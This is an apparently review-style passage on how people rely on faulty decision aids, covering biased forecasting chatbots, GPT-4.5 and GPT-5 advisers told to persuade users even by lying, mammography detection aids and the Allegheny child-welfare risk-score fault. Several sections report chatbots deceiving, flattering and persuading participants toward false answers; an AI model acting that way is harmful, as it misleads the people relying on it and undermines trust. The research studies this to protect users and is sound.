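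Much of this result comes from the Bitcoin question. It asked for the hash rate, a very large number that measures the computing power behind the currency. Many participants seem to have given Bitcoin's price in dollars instead, and those with the biased assistant were less likely to do so. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data and are unsure why the biased assistant prevented more of the confusion.

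People given the biased assistant still forecast more accurately than the control group, probably because a bad forecast can be much better than a wild guess. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights there are in a day could be wrong by a factor of ten, and a forecast that is 46% too high would bring them much closer. Schoenegger and colleagues report that most of the biased group's advantage came from making fewer forecasts so far off that the researchers had to cap the errors.

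The biased assistant looks worse when groups are compared by median error, which a few wild guesses barely affect. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the median errors averaged 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant. By this measure, the biased assistant nearly doubled the typical forecaster's error, though it kept others from giving absurd answers. This analysis was also done after the fact, and with the Bitcoin question included, the biased group had the lowest average of the three.

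A wrong forecast can also cancel out a user's own mistake. Suppose the true number is 100 and someone's first guess is 50. If they give the advice a weight of one-third, a forecast of 146 moves them to 82, while a much better forecast of 96 moves them only to 65. All the biased assistant's direct forecasts were too high, so it could have helped people who tended to guess low. Participants didn't record a forecast before consulting the chatbot, so their weight on advice can't be calculated to check whether this happened.

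The experiment also doesn't show that a biased assistant is better than none, because everyone in the control group had a chatbot too. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that the assistants did overall harm compared with working alone, but they acknowledge that their data can't rule it out. They also didn't test whether participants noticed the bias. Some may have rejected a forecast of nearly six times the true number of migrants, since the group given it did about as well on that question as the control group. The less extreme forecasts would have been harder to recognize as wrong, and participants couldn't check them against the outcomes until the end of December.

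## Chatbot advisers that are wrong every time

People who forecast with a biased chatbot had to wait weeks to learn how wrong it was. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, some participants learned the right answer immediately after each conversation with a chatbot, while others never learned it. Comparing the two groups shows how much users of a bad chatbot depend on being told the right answer.

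### Four conversations to build a record, a fifth to test it

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general knowledge. In one, they had to say which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). The researchers picked questions that people find hard, and students in the first two experiments got 49% right, no better than guessing.

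Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for and told it to persuade the participant, lying if that helped. To give the adviser a track record, they had it argue for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded.

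The first four questions were ones the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. In every group, the adviser agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on two. For people with outcome feedback, four errors in a row were strong evidence against the adviser. An observer who initially gave even odds to an adviser that is right 90% of the time and one that only guesses would end up at 625 to 1 in favor of guessing.

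Without feedback, participants could learn nothing from counting how often the adviser agreed with them, because the count was the same whether it was always right or always wrong. A lack of feedback usually only makes a perfect observer learn more slowly, but here participants could judge the adviser only by its arguments.

### What the record changed

The table shows how many participants in these conversations ended up with the adviser's answer to the fifth question. In the first two experiments, participants felt very unsure about this question, and the adviser was right about half the time. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% sure on average), so following the adviser was always a mistake.

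| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Adviser had been right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure of the fifth answer) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure of the fifth answer) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (sure and right) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (sure and right) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, since the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the adviser's record made a large difference. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 students to feedback or no feedback, whereas the first two experiments took place at different times.

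Even with feedback, people's skepticism depended on having an answer of their own to rely on. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The figure rose to 61% in the fifth conversation, when participants were unsure of their own answer.

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways in which feedback can fail: people may not change their stated opinion of an AI, may change it too little, or may change it but keep relying on the AI as before. Participants in the first experiment came close to the third, since they rated the adviser as unreliable but most still followed it. In the second experiment, people without feedback were also somewhat suspicious, but this didn't affect what they did. On a seven-point scale for how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave 4.0 to the one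 that had been wrong four times and 3.0 to the one that had been right four times. But they also gave 4.0 to the adviser that had been right twice.

In the third experiment, the participants with the *good* adviser were in the situation most like that of people whose trusted aid suddenly fails. Those who received feedback knew that the adviser had been right four times, including twice when they had been confidently wrong. When it then argued against a correct answer that they felt sure of, 67% gave that answer up, compared with 38% of those without feedback. With roughly 50 people in each group, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback therefore made people more vulnerable to a good adviser's first error, although it protected them from an adviser that was bad all along.

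It is harder to say how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues used participants' stated confidence to estimate that about 3% would have done so in the third experiment. That is probably too low, because confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, with 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence being wrong. Having a group answer the question again without an adviser would have measured this directly.

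### Reliance that starts high

In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the chatbot in their first conversation switched to its answer. After four conversations in which the chatbot was correct, the figure was 90%, an increase that could have been due to chance. When the chatbot had been wrong in two of the four, it was 55%. In the second experiment, where participants got no feedback, their reliance on the chatbot did not reliably rise or fall over the first four conversations.

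Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. This is mostly right, though a figure that starts at 83% has little room to rise. Comparing the first and fifth conversations also favors the first, because advisers usually argued for the truth in the first but did so only half the time in the fifth. A fairer comparison found a rise from 74% to 90%, which was just statistically significant. The gap between 38% and 67% in the third experiment also suggests that a confirmed good record adds to trust when people start with a firm opinion.

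In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) measured what people assume about an AI before they have any evidence. The 545 participants read five transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was genuine in each transcript, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The guesses came from GPT-4, but the researchers chose the transcripts so that it was right on one, two or three of the five. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

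Half of the participants were in groups that learned the AI's accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | 0 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

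When the AI's accuracy was hidden, people switched to its guess about equally often regardless of how accurate it was. They had almost no way to tell. They were right on only about 35% of the transcripts by themselves, and people who are close to guessing can't judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. They also got no feedback while they were deciding, and even with feedback, five cases would have been very few to judge from.

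When asked how many of the five guesses were correct, participants typically said three, whichever AI they had. Smaller groups who answered before seeing any of the guesses said much the same, so people seem to have expected this before they began. Their estimate happened to be right for the best AI but was three times too high for the worst.

The five-point loss with the worst AI is less certain than it looks. People who learned that this AI was right only 20% of the time relied on it less, and their accuracy didn't fall. But they finished about as accurate as those who didn't know (25% and 26%), because the uninformed group had started out higher. Both groups did badly before they saw any advice, probably because the transcripts that the AI got wrong were hard for people too.

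### Conversation against a bare hint

In the third experiment, half of the participants did not talk to the chatbot and instead saw a single message that named an answer as correct without giving reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who talked to the chatbot.

People followed both kinds of advice less often after a bad record. Among people with feedback, 25% followed the hint after four correct hints and 6% after four wrong ones. A bad record lowered the odds of following advice about fivefold for hints and about eightfold for conversations, a difference that could be due to chance. So conversation didn't stop people from learning from feedback, but it did make them more willing to follow the adviser in the first place. Even after learning of four errors, about one in five people gave up a correct answer for the chatbot's, compared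 with about one in seventeen for the hint.

Conversation also gave people a chance to find flaws in an argument. In the first four conversations without feedback, the chatbot persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Hints were no more persuasive when they were right (25%) than when they were wrong (32%). But people still accepted wrong answers more often after a conversation than after reading a hint.

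Participants who rejected a false argument didn't become more suspicious of the adviser afterward. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough of an answer to keep it, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is bad. If so, a user can reject several of a failing chatbot's arguments and still believe its answer to the next question.

The chatbot was good at keeping disagreements friendly. It would reply to an objection with something like "I get why you'd think that, but..." and then give a wrong explanation. It used such phrases more often when defending false answers than true ones. It also tended to be more successful when its opening message included flattery, although the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Flattery can't be the main reason for the chatbots' success, because GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5 in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive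 even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

Occasionally the chatbot abandoned the wrong answer it was defending, which gave users good reason to doubt it. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9), it backed down in 54% of conversations. This was rare on most questions, and GPT-5 never backed down in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the sourdough question and others like it.

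A misleading conversation can even improve people's opinion of the chatbot. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. People rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. Operators who overlooked an automatic monitor's failures also came to trust it more, but the participants in this study had read the chatbot's false claims.

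### Chatbots and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and gave some of them the adviser's role, with the same instruction to argue for an assigned answer. The others got advice from one of these people or from GPT-5, and all of them got feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with their adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start.

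Only the chatbot clearly benefited from a good record. In the fifth conversation, it persuaded 90% of participants if it had been right four times and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The cause may be the human advisers' explanations. Many of them had to defend answers they didn't understand, and the human advisers said something false in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. Participants gave similarly low estimates of how often consistently correct human and chatbot advisers had been wrong, yet rated the chatbot as more reliable (5.4 against 4.3 out of 7). They seem to have judged advisers partly by how well they explained themselves. That is sensible when good explanations come from people who know the answer, but a chatbot can produce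 a fluent explanation for either side. The comparison is weak evidence about expert human advisers, who would presumably have explained themselves better.

### Would other users do better?

People who were more confident in their answers were harder to persuade, but mainly when those answers were right. A chatbot arguing for a false answer would persuade an estimated 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right one and 60% of those who were 90% sure. People who enjoy effortful thinking also gave in less often, but a typical difference between people in this trait was associated with a gap of only about four percentage points. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability initially got more questions on those subjects right but were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of these self-ratings were "advanced", so experts might still be harder to persuade.

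Recognizing that an adviser was often wrong didn't help people work out why. In the first experiment, people whose adviser had been wrong four times thought it about as likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9). The reason matters because a chatbot that makes honest mistakes may still be useful on easy questions, while one told to mislead its user could do so on any question.

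The first three experiments used students from one American university, who had little reason to try hard because they earned nothing for right answers. In the first experiment, their conversations averaged 1.2 minutes out of a possible five. The adults in the fourth experiment also relied heavily on the chatbot, but they all received feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from the students.

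Paying people for accuracy would probably reduce the problem without removing it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people sought and followed the advice less and got more answers right. But they were still far less willing to say they didn't know than people without the AI.

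The difficulty of the questions matters more than the lack of pay. Someone who gets 80% of two-choice questions right would agree with a chatbot that is always wrong 20% of the time, and with one that is always right 80% of the time. Without feedback, a perfect observer could use this difference to tell the two chatbots apart after about four questions. The students couldn't, because the researchers had removed the difference by balancing and because the students were close to guessing on these questions anyway. The results apply best to people who consult a chatbot about something they don't understand, which is a common reason for consulting one.

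Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to defend its answer under all circumstances, but an ordinary faulty chatbot may hedge, or correct itself when a user objects. They also told participants not to look things up and excluded those who admitted doing so, while ordinary users are free to check. However, the consent form mentioned deception, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most users have. Participants had also known the adviser for only a few minutes, and someone who had had hundreds of good conversations with a chatbot would be slower to lose faith in it if it started to fail.

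## What helps users catch a failing aid

The students who consulted a bad chatbot learned to resist it only when they were told the right answers. Few workplaces can give feedback that quickly, so researchers have tried other kinds of help. They have let users see the aid fail during training, warned them, shown them how the aid reached its advice, and changed when the advice appears. Any of these could make people reject more bad advice simply by making them reject more advice overall, so their effect when the aid is right also matters.

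### Meeting failures in training

At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Dietrich Manzey and others had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve blocked or a sensor broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which appeared for ten seconds. They had already learned to diagnose faults by hand, so they knew enough to catch a wrong diagnosis.

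In the first experiment, with 24 participants, one group saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the other was only told that failures might occur. According to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), the first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. This was useful because participants who checked less thoroughly were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. But when there was no alarm, the first group monitored the system no more closely than the other.

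Bahner and colleagues warned all their participants that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten faults in training. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one.

| Failure in the test | Trained with missed faults | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 80% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 18% overlooked it | 22% overlooked it |
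| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The first row is consistent with 2 of 11 people in one group and 8 of 10 in the other, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. The second row shows that people who had only been warned caught up after a single real failure. Training let people learn that lesson when a missed fault did no harm. But it also increased their work in quiet periods, when the trained group made about 19 checks a minute and the others about 14.

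Experiencing missed faults did not protect people from following the wrong diagnosis. Both groups checked about 60% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's diagnoses. The few people who caught the wrong diagnosis had been checking 89% on average, compared with 49% for those who followed it. A later experiment with 45 people, tested a week after training, also found that those who had trained on an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis. People seem to learn to doubt a particular function of an aid rather than the whole aid. This is sensible, but it means trainers have to anticipate the kind of failure, which is hard to do for a covert fault.

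When the training failure does match the later one, a single example can be enough to help users catch it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students the same kind of aid and told all of them to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. After either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone got a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had met the early failure followed this later wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The evidence is moderate, because only 11 students made the error and a difference this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (exact test).

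Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. In the groups that worked with it longest, people who had met the early failure checked 97.4% of the relevant readings when the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The time they took to accept or reject a diagnosis did not differ significantly, so the extra checking seems to have taken little extra time. Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and recovered over the next ten or so faults, but checking stayed high for the whole two hours. So the kind of early error that puts people off a good forecasting program can be useful where the advice is easy to check.

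More checking would not have helped everyone catch the error. Of the 11 people who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When Reichenbach and colleagues questioned them immediately afterwards, four of the five seemed to have looked at the readings without fully taking them in. The mammogram readers whose gaze hardly changed may have failed in a similar way. Users can therefore follow an instruction to check everything without thinking about what they find.

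### Teaching people about their own limits

Someone who overestimates their own ability may reject good advice, and someone who underestimates it may accept bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial designed to help people judge their own performance more accurately. In the study, 249 online participants answered two batches of logical-reasoning questions with an AI's advice, and some of them took the tutorial.

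The tutorial seemed to improve people's estimates of their own scores. Among those who had misjudged their score on the first batch, the average gap between estimated and actual scores fell from 1.67 to 1.14. Some of this fall would probably have happened without a tutorial, because people selected for a bad estimate tend to make a better one next time. *Knowing About Knowing* also reports that the tutorial led some people who had underestimated themselves to overestimate their performance or become averse to the AI, and they then used its advice less well. Trust in the AI did not change.

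Liu reanalyzed the same data and found no evidence that the tutorial helped people when the advice was wrong. In those cases, the tutorial lowered accuracy by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 8.9 to a gain of 6.0. A small benefit remains possible, but there was little reason to expect a large one, because knowing that you are bad at logic puzzles doesn't tell you which of the AI's answers is wrong.

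### Warnings and accuracy figures

Melina Kunar's laboratory at the University of Warwick tests warnings on people without medical training. Participants learn to recognize a few cancers, which the researchers paste onto healthy mammograms, and then search a long series of images. Red boxes mark the areas that a detection program has supposedly flagged as suspicious.

In an experiment published in 2023, 40 participants looked for cancers on images where boxes marked suspected ones. Half read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that using the boxes wrongly could make them miss one. Which version they read made no difference to their errors. The researchers then asked half of 40 new participants to use the boxes, and told the other half that the boxes were often wrong and should be ignored. The warned group missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong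 place and raised fewer false alarms when a box appeared on a healthy image. When the box was right, they found as many cancers as the other group.

This looks like the effect a warning should have, but the warning made no detectable difference to cancers that had no box, which users must find without the aid's help. In a third experiment, where only one image in ten contained a cancer, the warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. The comparison group had also been urged to use the boxes, so part of the difference may reflect harm from that encouragement rather than a benefit of the warning. A group given neither message would have settled this. A hospital is also unlikely to buy an aid and then order its staff to ignore it.

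A more practical idea is to tell users how accurate the aid is. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) reports an experiment in which 645 people recruited online searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid boxed 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group. Half of the people with an aid learned this figure in advance, and a control group had no aid.

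Knowing the figure did not change how many cancers people missed. It led them to raise more false alarms with the two weaker aids, though the evidence for the 33% aid was slight. It did not change the number of false alarms with the 83% aid.

Kunar and colleagues offer two explanations. People who know an aid's accuracy may trust it too much, or they may stop using an aid they know is weak. Too much trust should have been clearest among people told the highest figure, but that group showed no effect. Underuse fits the results better, because people who knew they had a weak aid raised about as many false alarms as people with no aid, while people who had the weakest aid without knowing it was weak raised significantly fewer. Kunar and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the aid, so this explanation is an inference.

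If the announced figure is correct, it misled people by making the weakest aid sound less useful than it was. Of the 145 images that the aid left unmarked, four contained a cancer (2.8%), compared with eight of the 55 that it marked somewhere (14.5%). An unmarked image was less than half as likely as the average image to contain a cancer, so people had good reason to relax a little when they saw no box. The figure gave only the aid's sensitivity and left out that three-quarters of healthy images had no box, which made a missing box informative.

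Telling users an aid's accuracy can help when the aid is bad. In the television-show experiment, people followed the AI less when they learned that it was right only 20% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. But a figure given in advance can't reveal a later fault. If an aid's sensitivity falls from 83% to 50% without anyone knowing, users still see the old figure, which wrongly reassures them.

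### Search first, then see the advice

Another option is to change when the cues appear without changing the aid or its description. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared people who saw the boxes from the start with people who saw them only after searching the image themselves. The second group missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. This is a good result because accepting or rejecting boxes across the board would normally reduce one kind of error and increase the other. The disadvantage is that an aid used this way can't save users the work of fully searching each case.

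The benefit of working without the aid first probably depends on the task. Searching before any boxes appear makes sure that people look, because the boxes can't cut the search short. It gives less protection once they have looked and are unsure. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had recorded their own category first still abandoned about a third of their correct answers in favor of altered advice.

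People can also decide when to see advice. Liu cites research by Nair and others (2025) in which misleading advice influenced people less when they had asked for it than when it arrived unasked. However, when Kunar made the boxes optional, people seldom used them, and such rare use limits an aid's benefits as well as the harm it can do when it fails.

### Showing how the aid reached its advice

The heatmaps on chest X-rays did little for clinicians, but a display that shows the aid's calculations should be much easier to check. Shayne Loft's group in Perth tested such a display in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023).

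For each of 120 missions, 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. Hazards on the route, such as thunderstorms, could change all three. An aid recommended one vehicle, and it was reliable on 65% of missions for some people and on 90% for others. When it erred, it either left a hazard out of its calculation or counted the hazard at the wrong value.

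All participants saw the aid's final scores for both vehicles. Half also saw a symbol for each hazard the aid had counted and the number it had added or subtracted. The map showed the true values, so to catch an error these participants only had to notice a missing symbol or a number that didn't match. After every mission, they learned whether the aid had been right.

The fuller display helped people use good advice. People with this display both accepted the correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for people with the simpler display. They also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. People with the simpler display made better use of correct recommendations from the 90% aid than from the 65% aid, and the fuller display removed this gap.

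Seeing the arithmetic did not help people using the 90% aid reject bad advice. They rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when the arithmetic, including the error, was on screen and 67% when it wasn't. People using the 65% aid with the arithmetic shown rejected 76%. Each user of the 90% aid met at most 12 wrong recommendations, so these rates are rough, but they show no sign of a benefit. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people with a good aid didn't study the extra information closely. The faster decisions fit this explanation, although eye tracking would test it better.

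The same group later compared this kind of display with feedback meant to match users' trust to the aid's reliability. According to Liu's summary of that experiment (Tatasciore and Loft, 2025), showing more of the aid's reasoning made people use it more accurately, while the trust feedback added little. The logic tutorial had a similar result. Seeing the aid's arithmetic helps users decide whether to follow it in a particular case, whereas better-adjusted trust helps them decide how often to follow it.

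### Obvious errors and hard cases

How easily users notice a fault depends partly on which cases it affects. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how users' experience with an aid and the obviousness of its errors affect how well they estimate its reliability. Experience helps little unless the errors are obvious or someone points them out, because users will count an error they can't recognize as a success.

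Suppose a user chooses between two answers, gets 95% of easy cases right and 55% of hard ones, and sees equal numbers of both. The aid, which used to be always right, starts getting a fifth of all cases wrong. The user gets no feedback and can only compare the aid's answers with their own. The table shows how many cases a perfect observer with the same information would need to detect the fault at odds of 20 to 1, first by counting all agreements together and then by counting easy and hard cases separately. The numbers hold if the user's and the aid's errors are independent within each kind of case.

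| Where the aid's errors fall | Agreement before the fault | Agreement after the fault | Cases needed, one count | Cases needed, separate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on easy cases | 75% | 57% | 39 | 10 |
| Only on hard cases | 75% | 73% | about 2,900 | about 1,900 |

The aid makes the same number of errors in both rows. Users nearly always know the answer to an easy case, so a wrong recommendation stands out, but they are close to guessing on hard cases and learn very little from disagreeing with the aid. Keeping separate counts helps far less when all the errors are on hard cases, because even careful records of those cases are poor evidence.

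These errors are also the ones that users are least likely to correct. Someone who is right 55% of the time on hard cases has good reason to defer to an aid that used to be always right, and if they do, every new error goes uncorrected. The aid also still appears to work because it remains perfect on easy cases. The mammography program in the UK trial was somewhat similar, since most of the cancers it missed were difficult for readers too.

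Outcome feedback removes the difference between the two rows because it reveals errors on hard cases as clearly as errors on easy ones. Without such feedback, the only dependable remedy may be for someone else to periodically test the aid on hard cases with known answers. Training users on obvious failures wouldn't be enough, for the same reason that training on missed alarms wasn't. It could even backfire if a glaring mistake on an easy case led people to abandon an aid that still outperformed them on hard ones.

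### Better judgment or blanket distrust

Suppose a user follows 95% of an aid's right recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones, and there are only two possible answers, so a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. A warning could make this user follow the aid less in general, or it could improve their discrimination, which is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the table, each change cuts the share of wrong recommendations the user follows from 60% to 40%.

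| User | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions, aid right 90% of the time | Correct decisions, aid right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 60% | 89.5% | 67.5% |
| After a general retreat | 80% | 40% | 78% | 70% |
| After better discrimination | 95% | 40% | 91.5% | 77.5% |

An experiment that scored users only on the wrong recommendations would rate the two changes as equally good. But users who rely less on the aid lose 11.5 points while it is sound and gain 2.5 once it has fallen to chance, so relying less would help overall only if the aid were faulty more than four-fifths of the time. It is a good response to a fault the user has noticed, but as a permanent precaution it usually does more harm than good.

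In search tasks, researchers separate the two with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of healthy images wrongly called cancer)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A reader who finds 80% of cancers and raises false alarms on 20% of healthy images has a d′ of about 1.7. A reader who finds 60% and raises false alarms on 8% also has a d′ of about 1.7. The second reader is more cautious, but both tell cancers from healthy tissue about equally well.

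By this measure, the Warwick warning to ignore the boxes improved discrimination as well as making people more cautious in some conditions. When the boxes were wrong, the warned group had a higher d′ than the group urged to use them, whether cancers were frequent or rare. The warned group was also more cautious about reporting a cancer when cancers were rare, but not when they were frequent. Announcing the aid's accuracy lowered d′ and made people more willing to report a cancer.

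The Berlin results are harder to classify because trained students who rejected the wrong diagnosis might also have rejected more of the correct ones, and Reichenbach and colleagues don't report how many. But the students checked nearly every reading without taking longer, so better-informed decisions are a more natural explanation than blanket distrust. The fuller display in Perth improved users' ability to tell good advice from bad, but all of the gain came from accepting more good advice, which offers little protection if the aid gets worse.

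In the art experiment, people who were better at resisting misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice. Liu reports a correlation of −0.42 between accuracy with misleading advice and accuracy with correct advice, or −0.61 when resistance is measured by how little people's accuracy fell after they saw the misleading advice. The link was weaker among dermatologists. In a task like the art one, an employer who planted a few errors and picked the staff who resisted them best would tend to pick people who make poor use of an aid that works.

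## Aids that failed unannounced in real use

Employers rarely plant errors in decision aids, but the aids develop faults that nobody announces, and records sometimes show afterwards how users coped. One well-documented case comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners take reports of suspected neglect or abuse and recommend whether the county should investigate.

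In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its child welfare screeners a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It used county records on everyone involved to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20, which reflected the chance that a child would go into care or be reported again. If the score for going into care reached 18, the program also displayed a flag, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family.

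### Risk scores with missing history

Many of the scores were wrong because the program's live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could drop out of the calculation (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) reports that programmers had pointed some queries at tables that the data didn't reach until later in the process. This is a likely cause of the false zeros, though the document doesn't link the two.

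The researchers compared the score each screener saw with one recalculated later from corrected data. The recalculated score is what the program should have displayed, not necessarily the family's true risk. In a reanalysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) give counts for 10,946 reports up to the end of 2017. The displayed score matched the recalculated one for 22% of them, was too low for 53% and was too high for 24%. Most errors were small, but they had a large effect on the flags.

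| | Flag displayed | No flag displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Family should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Family should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The flag had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity above 99% when compared with the recalculated scores. It almost never appeared wrongly, but it was missing for more than two-thirds of the families that qualified.

The screeners nevertheless sent most of those families for investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that about 71% of all families that qualified for a flag were investigated, and the rate was about the same when the displayed risk of going into care was more than 12 points too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since investigators opened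 a case for more than half of the families with understated scores in this range, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

A system that investigated only flagged families would have missed 1,958 of the 2,849 that the flag was meant to catch. The screeners did far better, even though, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), they were unaware of the fault, which lasted until February 2019. This is good evidence for keeping a person in charge of the decision.

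Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They sent 66% of all flagged families for investigation, and 57% of those with a wrong flag. With only about 41 wrong flags, that difference could easily be due to chance. The 57% is also still above the average of about 45% for all families. Cheng and Chouldechova compared similar reports with the same displayed score and found that screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct, but only about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

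How child-welfare workers read scores may explain part of this. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If the Allegheny screeners did the same, a fault that turned high scores into middling ones would mostly have left them to their own judgment, while one that produced many false high scores might have done much more harm.

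### Were the screeners correcting the fault?

The fault didn't affect families at random, which makes the screeners' success harder to interpret. If screeners had only been compensating for the fault, a family with an understated score would have been as likely to face an investigation as a correctly scored family with the same recalculated score. In Fogliato and colleagues' analysis, the odds of investigation were about 70% higher for families with understated scores, or about 36% higher if the fault had also removed a flag. Some of these families must have looked worse to screeners in ways that the recalculated score didn't capture.

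The recalculation may also have exaggerated the pattern because it used later data. Details such as who was the suspected perpetrator can change as a case develops, so information found during an investigation could raise the recalculated score and make the original look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the false zeros. But neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so the two effects are hard to separate.

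Screeners also resisted many correct scores. The county reports that they and their supervisors left more than a third of the highest-risk families uninvestigated, partly because many of the children were older and staff didn't see the allegations as abuse or neglect. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) describes a survey of 18 screeners in early 2017. Seven said they always or almost always used the score in making their recommendation; the others used it less often, which limited how often a wrong score could mislead them.

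The score did seem to have some influence. Before the launch, 58% of the families that would have qualified for a flag were investigated, compared with 71% afterwards. But the county also changed its procedure at the same time, having screeners make recommendations on cases that supervisors had previously decided, so the score may not have caused the whole increase.

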